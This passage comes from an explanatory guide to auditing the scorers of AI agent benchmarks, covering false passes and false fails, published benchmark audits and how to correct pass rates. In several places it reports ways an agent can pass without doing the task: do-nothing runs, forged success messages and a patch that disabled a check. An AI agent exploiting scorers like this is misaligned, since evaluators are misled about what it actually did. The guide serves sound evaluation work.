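| Whole order refunded | Both items returned, with $40 and $12 refunded to the card | Fail | Only if | One that reads only the kettle's rows |
| Store credit | Kettle returned, $40 given as store credit | Fail | Only if | One that ignores where the money went |
| Duplicate refund | Kettle returned, two refunds of $40 to the card | Fail | Only if | One that asks for "at least one" refund |
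| Right refund, wrong order | A kettle from another customer's order returned, and $40 refunded for it | Fail | Only if | One that accepts any $40 kettle refund |

Whether store credit passes depends on the success set. It fails here because the customer asked for the money on the card and the shop's policy also requires that.

Of the three refund checks described earlier, only the before-and-after check gets all seven cases right. The equality check rejects the second correct solution because of its note. The list of required conditions accepts the refund of the whole order because the kettle's rows are correct and no condition covers the mug's rows. It would have rejected a single $52 refund entered against the kettle, so a tester who planted only that version of the mistake would have missed the gap. Creating each case with the shop's own tools helps, because they leave the same rows as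 an agent's mistake would.

Each near-miss should contain only one mistake. If the agent in the store-credit run also left the return unregistered, a scorer that never checks the card would still fail the run, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the card check works.

Testers should also include near-misses that make unrequested changes. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* edited correct runs to leave something out, enter a wrong value or add an unrequested change. Only the unrequested changes produced confirmed false passes. AppWorld's tests accepted a duplicate write in all six tasks built from two templates. With one count check added to each template's tests, they rejected all six duplicates and still passed every correct run. In WorkArena, a test of agents on workplace software, the form checker ran once after submission and accepted all 36 runs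 that had filled in a field nobody asked for.

### What a perfect result leaves open

A scorer that gets all seven cases right could still get others wrong. For example, the before-and-after check would not catch an agent that put another customer's address in the refund's note, and none of the seven cases tests for this.

In *AgentProofBench*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a scorer that judged all twelve test outcomes correctly and then accepted a run that had left out a required file. Two DeepSeek models had written scorers for tasks in copies of services such as Slack and Box, and this one was for a file-storage task. The task's instruction allowed two file layouts, and the scorer looked in the wrong place in one of them, so it found only eight of the nine required files. The twelve test outcomes did not cover that part of its code.

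The researchers also changed the starting data and retested the same scorers. Of the 172 that had scored every original case correctly, 163 did so on the matching new cases. One of the others still required a record's status to be "Active", although the record started as "Dormant" in the new data. It failed runs that correctly left the status alone and passed one that changed it to "Active". The refund checks could fail in the same way, because all three specify card 4417 and two specify $40. Those fixed values are fine for a single fixed task, but before using a check with other orders, the tester should repeat the seven cases with a different card and price.

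Testing a scorer only on incorrect outputs, however many, can't show whether it also rejects correct ones. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports that its scorer rejected all 28,808 incorrect outputs in an automated test. A further audit found that it accepted 3 of 800 outputs labelled invalid and rejected 6 of 400 labelled valid. The six rejected outputs were different ways of dividing the same surface into small pieces.

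Passing the tests is still good evidence that a scorer is reliable. In another experiment by Ning and colleagues, scorers determined when an agent could hand over its work. The experiment ran 44 pairings of a scorer and an agent from two starting points each. In 33 pairings, the scorer had made no mistakes on its test cases. Of those, 32 delivered correct work from both starting points, compared with one of the other 11.

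### Veritas's audit of official scorers

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of test to the official scorers of six benchmarks. For τ²-bench, it derived the cases automatically from each task's reference solution. It removed a step or changed one value to a neighbouring one to create a near-miss, and added a harmless step, such as an extra lookup, to create a second correct solution.

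Test cases can be faulty too, so the researchers set five conditions for trusting a set of them:

1. The official scorer accepts the reference solution.
2. The set includes some cases that the scorer accepts and some that it rejects.
3. Deleting any one check from the scorer changes the verdict on at least one case.
4. A person examines every unexpected verdict and decides whether the case or the scorer is wrong.
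5. Three repetitions give the same verdicts.

The third condition shows where cases are missing. Deleting the card condition from the refund check, for example, should make the store-credit case start to pass. If the deletion changes no verdict, the set needs another near-miss.

The fourth matters because a planted error may turn out to be harmless. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark for work on office documents, planted 180 errors and its scorers caught 174. At least one of the six misses was reasonable, since the "error" only altered a display setting unrelated to the task. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Zhang and colleagues cut short the reference script or damaged its output, which gave 133 altered results. The official tests accepted 44 of them, but on inspection 34 of those 44 met every requirement. The other ten were real false passes. (The researchers applied only the first, second and fourth conditions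 to Terminal-Bench and its science version.)

| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Faults confirmed by running a case |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 tasks accept a wrong result or reject a correct one |
| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 tasks accept a near-miss, and 24 more let a do-nothing run through the database comparison |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 tasks give full marks to a correct fix with one section removed |
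| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 tasks get a different verdict on identical input, and 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6 tasks accept a defective output |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 3 tasks accept a defective output |

The last two rows look better than they should because the researchers could test only the 33 Terminal-Bench tasks and 39 science tasks whose reference solutions worked in their set-up.

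In τ²-bench, 57 of the 146 airline and banking tasks were deficient. Of these, 33 accepted a near-miss, and their checks rejected an average of 53% of the near-misses built for them. The other 24 were all airline tasks whose correct solution leaves the database unchanged, as in the 38% of airline tasks that a do-nothing agent could pass in the original τ-bench. In 23 of the 24, nothing else counted towards the score, so a do-nothing run got full marks.

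The scorer rejected none of the second correct solutions to τ²-bench tasks, but this is weak evidence that it avoids false fails. Those solutions only added an extra lookup, which leaves the database unchanged, so a database comparison would not detect the difference. A solution that ended in a different acceptable booking would be a much harder test, and earlier audits of τ-bench found tasks where the scorer rejected legitimate alternatives.

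MCP-Atlas, which tests how agents use tools, relies on one model judge for all its tasks. The judge's instructions allow numbers within 5% of the correct value. Zhang and colleagues tested the judge with values near that limit. On 100 tasks it rejected values 4% off, and on 40 it accepted values 6% off.

For Agents' Last Exam, a model read the scoring code and reported 723 suspected faults. A second model tried to refute them and failed to refute 158. The researchers ran test cases for 70 of the suspected faults, confirming 36 and refuting two. Almost all the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks in their set-up. One scorer compares only five totals for a set of customer transactions, and gives full marks even if the agent assigns every transaction to "unknown customer".

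### How Veritas writes a scorer

The audit was preparation for the paper's main subject, Veritas, a system that writes scorers for tasks that don't have one. Veritas gives a coding agent the task, the starting state and three kinds of help, but no reference solution or example runs.

Veritas gives the agent that writes the checks a list of the evidence the scorer will receive, with a rule that the state overrides the transcript whenever both bear on a requirement. If no evidence can settle a requirement, the agent must leave it unchecked rather than invent a test. Veritas also supplies a searchable library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, airlines and banking, for requirements that the task doesn't mention. Finally, it gives nine principles for writing checks, one of which is to use the weakest comparison that still separates correct from incorrect work.

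After the agent finishes, the software tests the scorer. If the scorer crashes or passes something known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting state, it gets one rewrite. The new version replaces the old one only if it has neither problem. The test is weaker on τ²-bench, where the software checks only that the file exists and loads.

One of Veritas's scorers shows how to get known answers without a reference solution. The task was to write a program that finds damage in a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. The environment came with a placeholder program that always answers "the centre of the plate". A scorer written without Veritas's help passed the placeholder because it tested programs only on signals from an undamaged plate, so it could check the form of an answer but not its accuracy. Veritas's scorer simulated damage at three points away from the centre and required each answer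 to fall within 3 cm of the damage. It failed the placeholder and passed the reference solution.

In another task, the agent had to pick out certain cysteines, a kind of amino acid, in six protein sequences. Scorers written with two other tools relied on wrong guesses at the full answer, so they rejected the reference solution. Veritas's scorers checked only the format and whether every listed position was a cysteine, so they would pass an agent that listed the wrong cysteines. They still agreed with the official verdict on all seven test cases, because none of those cases was a well-formed wrong answer.

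The researchers measured agreement with official verdicts by κ, counting a missing verdict as an error. With the model GLM-5.2, Veritas scored 0.79 on τ²-bench, 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.55 on Terminal-Bench-Science and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench. It beat seven general-purpose coding tools on all four, but led the best of them by only 0.03 to 0.08. Two identical runs of Claude Code, the runner-up on τ²-bench, differed by 0.08, so the ranking at the top is uncertain. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, OpenAI's Codex scored higher than Veritas on all three benchmarks where the researchers could compare them.

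The evidence for the nine principles is stronger. Without them, Veritas's κ on τ²-bench fell from 0.79 to 0.25, because the agent wrote more conditions and rejected more correct runs. Even with them, Veritas's Terminal-Bench scorers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, though they rejected 97% of the do-nothing runs.

### How well models write scorers

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability on a larger scale. It has 222 tasks from six agent benchmarks and 4,993 hidden cases, of which 1,566 should pass and 3,427 should fail.

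| Kind of case | Correct verdict | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | Pass | 222 |
| Other correct solutions | Pass | 1,344 |
| Ordinary errors, such as unfinished work and near-misses | Fail | 2,629 |
| Attacks on the scorer, such as a forged success message | Fail | 798 |

The researchers began with 267 tasks and dropped 45 because of faults in the original benchmarks. The 45 included all 37 Terminal-Bench tasks, 35 of which were dropped because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. For each remaining task, the researchers required cases that would expose three useless scorers: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything and one that accepts only the reference solution.

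A model's result is the percentage of successes its scorers accept plus the percentage of failures they reject, minus 100. Perfect scorers get 100, and scorers that always give the same verdict get 0. If every case gets a verdict, the result equals a − b from earlier, in percentage points, since a + (1 − b) − 1 = a − b. A result of 60 would then mean that each extra percentage point in an agent's true success rate adds only 0.6 points to its measured success rate, if real runs resemble the test cases.

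Yin and colleagues ran 19 models in the same coding tool. The results ranged from 10.6 to 62.1, and GPT-6 Astra had the highest. Its scorers accepted 67% of the successes and rejected 95% of the failures. All 19 models were better at rejecting failures than at accepting successes. The best result in any tool was 66.2, for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

Results were much worse on the 80 tasks where success depends on an agent's interactions with an environment or the state it leaves there. On average, the models' scorers accepted only 28% of the successes, compared with 79% in tasks that check individual tool calls. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, 34.6, and its scorers accepted 41% of the successes. GPT-5.6 Sol's scorers accepted none of the attacks on these tasks, but they also rejected or failed to judge 77% of the correct solutions.

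Scorers that rejected every case produced most of the false fails, 88% to 96% in each of the nine models that the researchers analysed in detail. Running a reference solution would have exposed all of these scorers. The models didn't have a reference solution, but they could write a solution themselves and test the scorer on it.

Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty scorers written by GPT-6 Astra to see why these tests hadn't helped. In eight cases, the model submitted the scorer even though it had never seen a correct solution pass. One of these scorers, for a banking task, rejected all nine correct solutions because they used a harmless query missing from its list of permitted tools. In the other eight cases, the model's own solution passed because it relied on the same mistaken assumption as the scorer. One scorer, for a repair to the web framework Django, banned changes to any file with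 a certain common name. The model tested it with a repair in a different file, but all four hidden correct solutions changed a file with the banned name.

The second correct solution should therefore come from someone who hasn't seen the scorer's code. Otherwise it will probably differ from the reference only in ways the scorer's author had already thought of.

### When the reference answer is wrong

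Another reason for independence is that running the reference solution cannot reveal errors in the reference answers. Liu and colleagues found 28 defects in their own scorers, and some were errors of this kind.

Suppose the kettle shop's designer creates the expected tables by running a reference script, and a bug in the script sends refunds to the customer's newest card instead of the one used for the purchase. The expected tables then contain the wrong card. When the designer tests the scorer on the reference solution, the tables match because the same script produced both. The do-nothing agent and the near-misses fail, as they should. The error appears only when an agent refunds the right card and is marked as failing, and then it looks like the agent's mistake.

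An error of this kind survived in one of Liu and colleagues' industrial-control tasks. The reference program's timing was off by one scan (a single cycle of a control system), which contradicted a worked example in the task's specification. The reference answers matched the reference program in every comparison. The researchers noticed the error only when three models produced identical logs, all one scan earlier than the reference. Their remedy is to work out some expected answers by hand from the specification. In the kettle shop, someone would read the order, write down "$40 to card 4417" and compare that with the stored row.

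Agreement among failing agents can also be a sign that the task is faulty. In another task, three models produced identical foreign-currency figures and failed because the reference answer included a scale factor that the specification never defined. But the majority can also be wrong. Four programs once agreed on an area that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. Before measuring the area, the software that generated the answer had repaired a shape whose edges crossed, while the scoring code measured the unrepaired shape.

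The researchers also solved every case using the method the specification prescribed, to see whether the required accuracy was possible. Four tolerances were too tight for those methods, and the researchers removed one case because nobody could show that it was solvable.

One of the two false-pass defects came from a pass mark of 90%. The task required 13 correct circuit designs, but 12 earned full marks, so a program passed even though the scorer had proved one of its circuits wrong. A percentage pass mark makes sense for measurements that vary a little, but not for a condition that must always hold.

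Liu and colleagues found mostly false fails, while Zhang and colleagues found mostly false passes in their audit. Their methods probably explain much of the difference. Investigating surprising failures mostly turns up false fails, and Zhang and colleagues planted many wrong results but few very different correct ones. A tester who uses only one of these methods will probably get a biased view of the scorer's faults.

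### Auditing a task by reading it

Some faults can be found without running anything. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, which gives a language model a task's instruction, reference solution, scoring script and environment settings and asks where they conflict. The model checks each part in turn, merges findings that a single fix would resolve, and reports the remaining findings with evidence and a confidence level. People then decide which findings are correct.

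One task in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, had an instruction that conflicted with its scoring script. The instruction required drugs in SMILES, a notation for molecular structure, but the script searched for the name "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instruction would fail. Human reviewers had missed this over several rounds.

ScienceAgentBench's developers confirmed 12 defects in it. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified ten of them exactly from the task files alone. That figure is flattering because the 12 defects came from the researchers' own audit, and nobody knows how many others the audit missed.

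BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, is a fairer test. Experts had independently reviewed 50 of its tasks and corrected 17, and Tu and colleagues split those corrections into 24 issues. Five models together identified 20 of the 24 exactly (83.3%), while the best single model identified 13 (54.2%). The whole audit cost less than $15.

This coverage came with many doubtful findings. The five models produced 383 findings on the 50 tasks, including duplicates, and 111 of them matched an expert's issue at least partly. Another 24 pointed to five likely defects that the experts hadn't corrected. One was a reference solution that silently dropped two samples that the instruction never mentioned. The remaining two thirds were mostly generic warnings, objections to defensible scientific choices or minor clarifications. Sorting through the unmatched findings took less than an hour, which seems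 reasonable for this coverage.

However, these results are weak evidence of how well BenchGuard finds faults in scorers, because only one of the 36 known issues in the two benchmarks was in a scoring script. Of the rest, 28 were in the instructions and seven in the reference solutions. BenchGuard also leaves out interactive tasks that lack a deterministic check. For the kettle shop, it might flag the mismatch between the policy and the expected card, but the tester would still need to run the duplicate refund to find out whether the scorer accepts it.

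## How often scorers are wrong, and how to correct for it

Running the duplicate-refund case shows whether a scorer accepts a duplicate refund, but not how often agents issue one. To find out how often a scorer is wrong in use, somebody has to judge independently whether real runs succeeded and count the scorer's wrong verdicts. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, mostly for runs that the scorer had marked as failures.

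### Wrong fails on websites and desktops

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (July 2026) re-examined 150 public runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each reviewed all 150, using the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' verdicts or each other's. Those 104 included every run on which the models disagreed and a random 30 on which they agreed. For the remaining 46, the researchers accepted the models' shared verdict.

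They concluded that 23 of the 150 fails, or 15.3%, were wrong, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%.

| Benchmark | Fails checked | Scorer rejected good work | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The 15.3% combines two problems. In 16 runs (10.7%), the scorer wrongly failed an agent that had done the task, which is a false fail. In the other seven, the agent couldn't have done the task. One OSWorld task, for example, asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data. As with WebArena's request limits, a fail on such a task is accurate but isn't evidence about the agent's skill.

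The scorer errors were most common in WebArena, at 21.7% of the fails checked, and the audit found none in WorkArena. The difference may come from what each benchmark checks. WebArena often compares an agent's answer with stored text, and a correct answer can take many forms. In one run, the agent correctly picked out five book recommendations from a forum but was still marked as failing. WorkArena reads particular fields in workplace records, where a correct value usually has only one form. It may also reject few runs because its checks cover less, since its form checker accepted all 36 constructed runs with an extra field filled in. Or the agents may have succeeded less often on WorkArena, which would leave fewer successes for the scorer to reject.

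However, 24 runs are too few to show that WorkArena's fail verdicts are reliable. If one in ten were wrong, a sample of 24 would still contain no errors about 8% of the time. The 95% interval for the error rate is 0% to about 14% for WorkArena and about 10% to 42% for WebArena. If the two benchmarks had the same error rate, all five errors would fall in the WebArena sample only about 2% of the time, so the rates probably differ. But these two benchmarks had the highest and lowest error rates of the five, and comparing the extremes makes a chance gap more likely.

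The published interval for the whole audit also leaves out disagreement between reviewers. On the 104 runs that every reviewer labelled, Claude Sonnet judged that 7.7% of the fails were wrong, while one of the human groups put the figure at 20.2%. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 scorer errors instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10, so an audit that uses only text will probably miss some errors.

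### Few wrong fails, many rejected successes

In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed every run that the scorer failed instead of a sample. WebArena-Lite is a selection of 165 WebArena tasks. GPT-5.5 attempted each one in four settings, which differed in the step limit and in whether the agent received written guidance. The scorer passed 192 of the 660 runs.

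In this October 2026 review, reviewers changed a fail to a success only if the recorded environment or the final answer showed that the agent had met the request. The agent's own notes didn't count as evidence. In one run, the agent entered the dates for a sales report but never ran the report. It claimed substantial progress in its notes, but the fail stood. The reviewers found 47 successes among the 468 fails, and correcting them raised the score by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the setting.

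Most of these corrections seem easy to defend, such as giving credit for a right answer in an unexpected format or for a completed change that the final rule missed. A few are more doubtful, such as the cases Gan and colleagues list where the agent reached the correct result but then ended with an action the software couldn't accept. An agent that finds an answer but doesn't submit it properly has arguably not finished the task.

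The third review covers much harder work. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 research tasks built from physicists' own projects. A program checks the agent's numbers, and a model judge reviews the paper the agent writes. GPT-6 Astra attempted each task three times. The task writers explained why its runs had failed, and a team of physicists compared their explanations with the transcripts and files.

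You et al. found that nine of the 168 runs had been wrongly scored as failures. Eight of the errors came from faults in the task, such as unclear instructions or an overly strict tolerance, and one from the judge. Correcting them raised the number of passes from 25 (14.9%) to 34 (20.2%). You et al. then repaired the faulty tasks and repeated or regraded the affected runs. The new pass rate was 19.6%, which is good evidence that the correction was about right.

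Task authors may be slow to admit that their own tests are wrong, so nine could be an undercount. You et al. mention that contributors sometimes design tests to keep pass rates low, and even an expert's correct solution may then fail.

| Benchmark | Fails that were wrong | Successes that the scorer rejected |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Lite | 47 of 468 (10%) | 47 of 239 (20%) |
| FrontierPhysics | 9 of 143 (6%) | 9 of 34 (26%) |

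FrontierPhysics has the smaller share of wrong fails, but its scorer rejected a larger share of successes. Most attempts at its tasks really did fail, so the nine wrong fails are only 6% of all fails but more than a quarter of the agent's successes, assuming that all 25 passes were real. In the earlier notation, the scorer rejects a share 1 − a of successes, while the share of fails that are wrong is p(1 − a)/(1 − q), which also depends on how often the agent succeeds. A reader who sees only the 6% could easily conclude that the scorer is accurate.

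### The end of SWE-bench Verified

Audits of coding tests go back further, and they have found serious errors both in rejecting valid solutions and in accepting invalid ones. In 2024, OpenAI hired 93 developers to review 1,699 problems from SWE-bench. According to Zhang and colleagues, the developers flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions, and the review discarded 68.3% overall. OpenAI drew the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

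Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, rechecked three agents' passing patches (changes to the code). They first ran all of each project's tests, whereas the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the problem. With the full set, 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

They then had a language model write tests that would pass with the agent's patch and fail with the developers' patch, or the other way round. These tests showed that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the developers' patches. Different behaviour isn't necessarily wrong, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. From all this they estimated that about 11% of passing patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by a little over six percentage points.

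One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library that, in one mode, wrongly reported that coordinates were imaginary. The agent's patch turned off the check in that mode, which stopped the false error but also let the library accept coordinates that really were imaginary. The benchmark's tests missed this because they never used imaginary coordinates in that mode.

*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises an earlier manual review of 251 patches from an agent built on GPT-4. The review found that 12.75% of the patches were incorrect but passed. That agent is now old, and newer agents may fail in other ways.

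In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that the tests still rejected correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. They found material faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked functionality that the description didn't mention. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description never named, so a working solution that used any other name would fail.

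OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% isn't a rate for the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. The audit didn't cover the other 362.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that models had been trained on the problems or their solutions. For certain tasks, every frontier model it tested could reproduce the developers' fix or specific details of the problem's text. Contamination compounded the problem of faulty tests, because a model that has memorized a solution may also have memorized the arbitrary name that a test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled a parameter from the software's release notes. The tests required that parameter but the problem description didn't, so an equally skilled model that hadn't memorized it would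 probably have failed.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also broken.

Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, also audited SWE-bench Pro. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had a model judge whether each solution was correct. SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of the wrong solutions and rejected 24% of the correct ones. For DeepSWE, the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve has an obvious interest in this result, and the model may have misjudged some solutions. The audit is still better designed than most, because it measures both kinds of error on the same runs.

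### What an audit of fails leaves out

A review that examines only fails cannot find false passes, so its corrections can only raise a score. The July audit and the review of WebArena-Lite both examined only fails. The FrontierPhysics correction also only moves runs from fail to pass.

Gan and colleagues corrected WebArena's scores upward by several points. Zhu and colleagues, who looked for ways to pass without doing the task, found that faults in WebArena's string matching had overstated agents' performance by 5.2%. Both findings can be right, since string matching can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. The true success rates on WebArena-Lite may therefore be lower than the corrected rates.

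Zhu and colleagues also give the widest count of faulty benchmarks. In 2025 they applied their checklist to ten popular ones and found that seven violated outcome validity, the condition that an agent passes if and only if it succeeds at the task. Seven had problems with task validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. One bad check among hundreds is enough for a benchmark to be counted, so these figures are good evidence that popular benchmarks can have unsound scorers, but they don't measure the share of verdicts that are wrong. Developers have since repaired some of these benchmarks.

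METR (2026) instead reviewed only passes. Four maintainers of three open-source projects examined 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder. METR found that the maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after it adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

The half of the passes that maintainers rejected may include code that fixes the problem, because maintainers applied a stricter standard than the benchmark and can reject a working fix for being hard to maintain, for instance. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would. METR may also have missed false failures, because it assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every solution that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit makes this assumption doubtful for the problems with overly strict tests.

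### Correcting a pass rate with a sample of verdicts

A tester who wants an accurate success rate has to check some of the runs the scorer passed and some of the runs it failed. Suppose the kettle shop's agent handles 500 return requests, and the scorer passes 300 of the runs and fails 200. The tester picks 50 passes and 50 fails at random and examines each closely.

| Verdict | Runs | Checked | Found wrong | Estimated real successes |
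|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 300 | 50 | 4 (8%) | 276 |
| Fail | 200 | 50 | 6 (12%) | 24 |

If the samples are typical, 92% of the passes and 12% of the fails are real successes. The estimated true success rate is

0.6 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.552 + 0.048 = 0.60.

The correction leaves the success rate at 60%, because the estimated 24 false passes and 24 false fails cancel out. The original score is therefore good enough for anyone who only wants the overall rate. But the 48 errors are 9.6% of all verdicts, so they will often mislead anyone who uses individual verdicts, perhaps to choose runs for training or to study why the agent fails. About one in eight of the runs marked as failures actually succeeded.

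The original score was accurate, so correcting only the mistaken fails would have made it too high, at 64.8%, and correcting only the mistaken passes would have made it too low, at 55.2%.

The estimate needs an interval, because 50 runs of each kind is a small sample. Call the share of wrong verdicts x among the passes and y among the fails. The standard error of the estimate is approximately

√[ q²x(1 − x)/50 + (1 − q)²y(1 − y)/50 + (1 − x − y)²q(1 − q)/500 ].

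The first two terms allow for chance in which runs the tester checked, and the third for chance in how the 500 runs turned out. With the numbers above, this gives

√(0.00053 + 0.00034 + 0.00031) ≈ 0.034.

The 95% interval for the corrected score extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about 53% to 67%. The uncorrected score's interval would be 56% to 64%, which is narrower only because it doesn't account for the scorer's errors. The share of wrong verdicts is also uncertain, at roughly 4% to 15%.

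Most of the uncertainty comes from the limited number of checked runs. Checking another 200, split evenly between passes and fails, would narrow the interval to about 5 points on either side. Running the agent another 500 times without checking more runs would narrow it only to about 6 points.

This formula treats the runs as independent. If the 500 runs were ten attempts at each of 50 tasks, one faulty task could produce ten wrong verdicts, and the interval would be too narrow. In FrontierPhysics, the reviewers marked all three attempts at each of two tasks as false fails. FrontierPhysics therefore also calculates intervals by resampling whole tasks instead of single runs, and a tester who runs each task more than once should do the same.

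### Choosing and checking the sample

The calculation works only if the tester picks the runs at random. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) acknowledges that its own audit fell short. One of the researchers chose 90 of 180 transcripts by hand, partly because automatic detectors had flagged them, so the results describe only those 90. The reviewer could also see the automatic labels, and for 67 of the 90 transcripts confirmed them all in one step, which makes agreement more likely.

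Lopsided labels also made one of the detectors, which looked for signs that an agent had genuinely checked its work, seem better than it was. The human label was "no" in 75 of 81 cases, and the detector's κ was only 0.29.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), the reviewer couldn't see the judge's verdict or which model had produced the transcript. The researchers chose a mix of runs that the judge had flagged, runs that it hadn't, and borderline cases, then weighted the results to match the full set. This design is good for finding rare errors, but they checked only ten runs for each judge, so the resulting rates are rough.

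*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on data analysis, used a similar method with more cases. Its experts reviewed 40 decisions at which the agent should have stopped. The cases were chosen partly by the scorer's verdict, and the results were then reweighted. The experts estimated that agents acted on invalid evidence in their reports 47% of the time, but even with 40 cases the interval was wide, from 31% to 61%.

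A tester should also break the results down by type of task. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) re-examined a random 20% of its scored results by hand, and the human reviewer agreed with 261 of the 272 verdicts (96%). All 11 disagreements came from one benchmark, where a judge had scored 245 of the results, so the overall figure mostly describes that benchmark. The reviewer agreed with the other 27 verdicts, but 27 is too few to show that those scorers are better.

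### Correcting with known error rates

Sometimes a tester already has estimates of a, the share of successes that the scorer accepts, and b, the share of failures that it accepts. The formula for the observed pass rate, q = pa + (1 − p)b, then rearranges to

p = (q − b)/(a − b).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With q = 0.60, a = 0.90 and b = 0.10, the agent's estimated true success rate is 0.50/0.80 = 0.625, slightly higher than the measured 0.60.

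These error rates differ from the percentages in the table above, where 8% of the *passes* were false, because b is the share of real *failures* that pass. The table implies that the scorer passed 24 of 200 real failures and 276 of 300 real successes, so b is 0.12 and a is 0.92. With these values, the formula gives (0.60 − 0.12)/(0.92 − 0.12) = 0.60, as before.

Dividing by a − b also magnifies the random error in the score. With 500 runs and a and b known exactly, the interval around 62.5% is about 57% to 68%. If the tester estimated a and b from 100 cases each, the interval widens to about 55% to 70%. It keeps widening as a and b get closer together, until the estimate is useless.

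This method is attractive because nobody has to check the new agent's runs. Skipping that check is also a weakness, because a and b can change from one agent to the next.

The earlier kettle-shop check ignores which card received the refund. Suppose the tester constructs ten kinds of failure, one of which is a refund to the wrong card. The scorer accepts that one and rejects the rest, so the tester measures b as 0.10. But a real agent's mix of failures can differ from the tester's. If 30% of a new agent's failures are refunds to the wrong card, b is 0.30 for that agent. With the same score of 60% and the same a, its true success rate is 50%, so correcting the score to 62.5% using the tester's b would move it in the wrong direction.

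DeepSWE may be a real example of such a gap. About a third of its tasks accepted the incomplete fixes that Zhang and colleagues constructed, yet its tests accepted only 0.3% of the wrong solutions in Datacurve's audit of real runs. Agents may rarely produce a fix that is perfect except for one missing section, or Datacurve's judge may have overlooked what was missing. The two results therefore don't settle how good the tests are.

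The value of a can also change, for instance if a new agent finds valid solutions that the scorer's author never considered. On SWE-bench Verified, a model that remembers the names in the original fix will have more of its working solutions accepted than one that doesn't. A model judge's verdicts can also depend on who made the agent. When You and colleagues regraded runs with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, it was more lenient than their usual judge towards runs from its own model family.

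An impossible corrected score shows that the rates don't apply. Datacurve's figures for SWE-bench Pro are a = 0.76 and b = 0.085, which correct a score of 50% to about 61%, but a score of 80% to 106%. A model that scores 80% must be getting more of its solutions accepted than the models in Datacurve's sample, whether legitimately or not. Most mismatches are less obvious, so it's better to base the correction on a sample of the scorer's verdicts on the new agent. Known rates are useful mainly for a quick estimate, or for a new version of an agent that probably fails in the same ways as the old one.

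### What a report of results should state

Gan and colleagues recommend publishing the original score and the corrected one together, along with the rules for changing a verdict. Readers can then see how much of the result depends on the reviewers. For the same reason, a report should include enough about the scorer for somebody else to judge it:

- what counted as success, including any disputed outcomes and how the designer settled them
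- the versions of the tasks, the environment and the scorer, and the exact model and instructions behind any model judge
- the numbers of passes, fails and runs without a verdict
- how many passes and how many fails people checked, how they chose them, what evidence they had, and whether they could see the verdicts
- the false passes, false fails and unclear cases they found, for each type of task where possible
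- the corrected success rate with its interval
- the scorer's results on constructed cases, including the score of a do-nothing agent

Unclear cases need their own count because leaving them out can hide errors. If all five unclear runs in the July audit had also been wrong fails, the share of wrong fails would have been 18.7% instead of 15.3%.

The testers should also publish the transcripts, screenshots and final states if privacy and security allow. The July audit ran no agents of its own and depended entirely on such records.

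For the kettle shop, most of the results would fit in a short paragraph:

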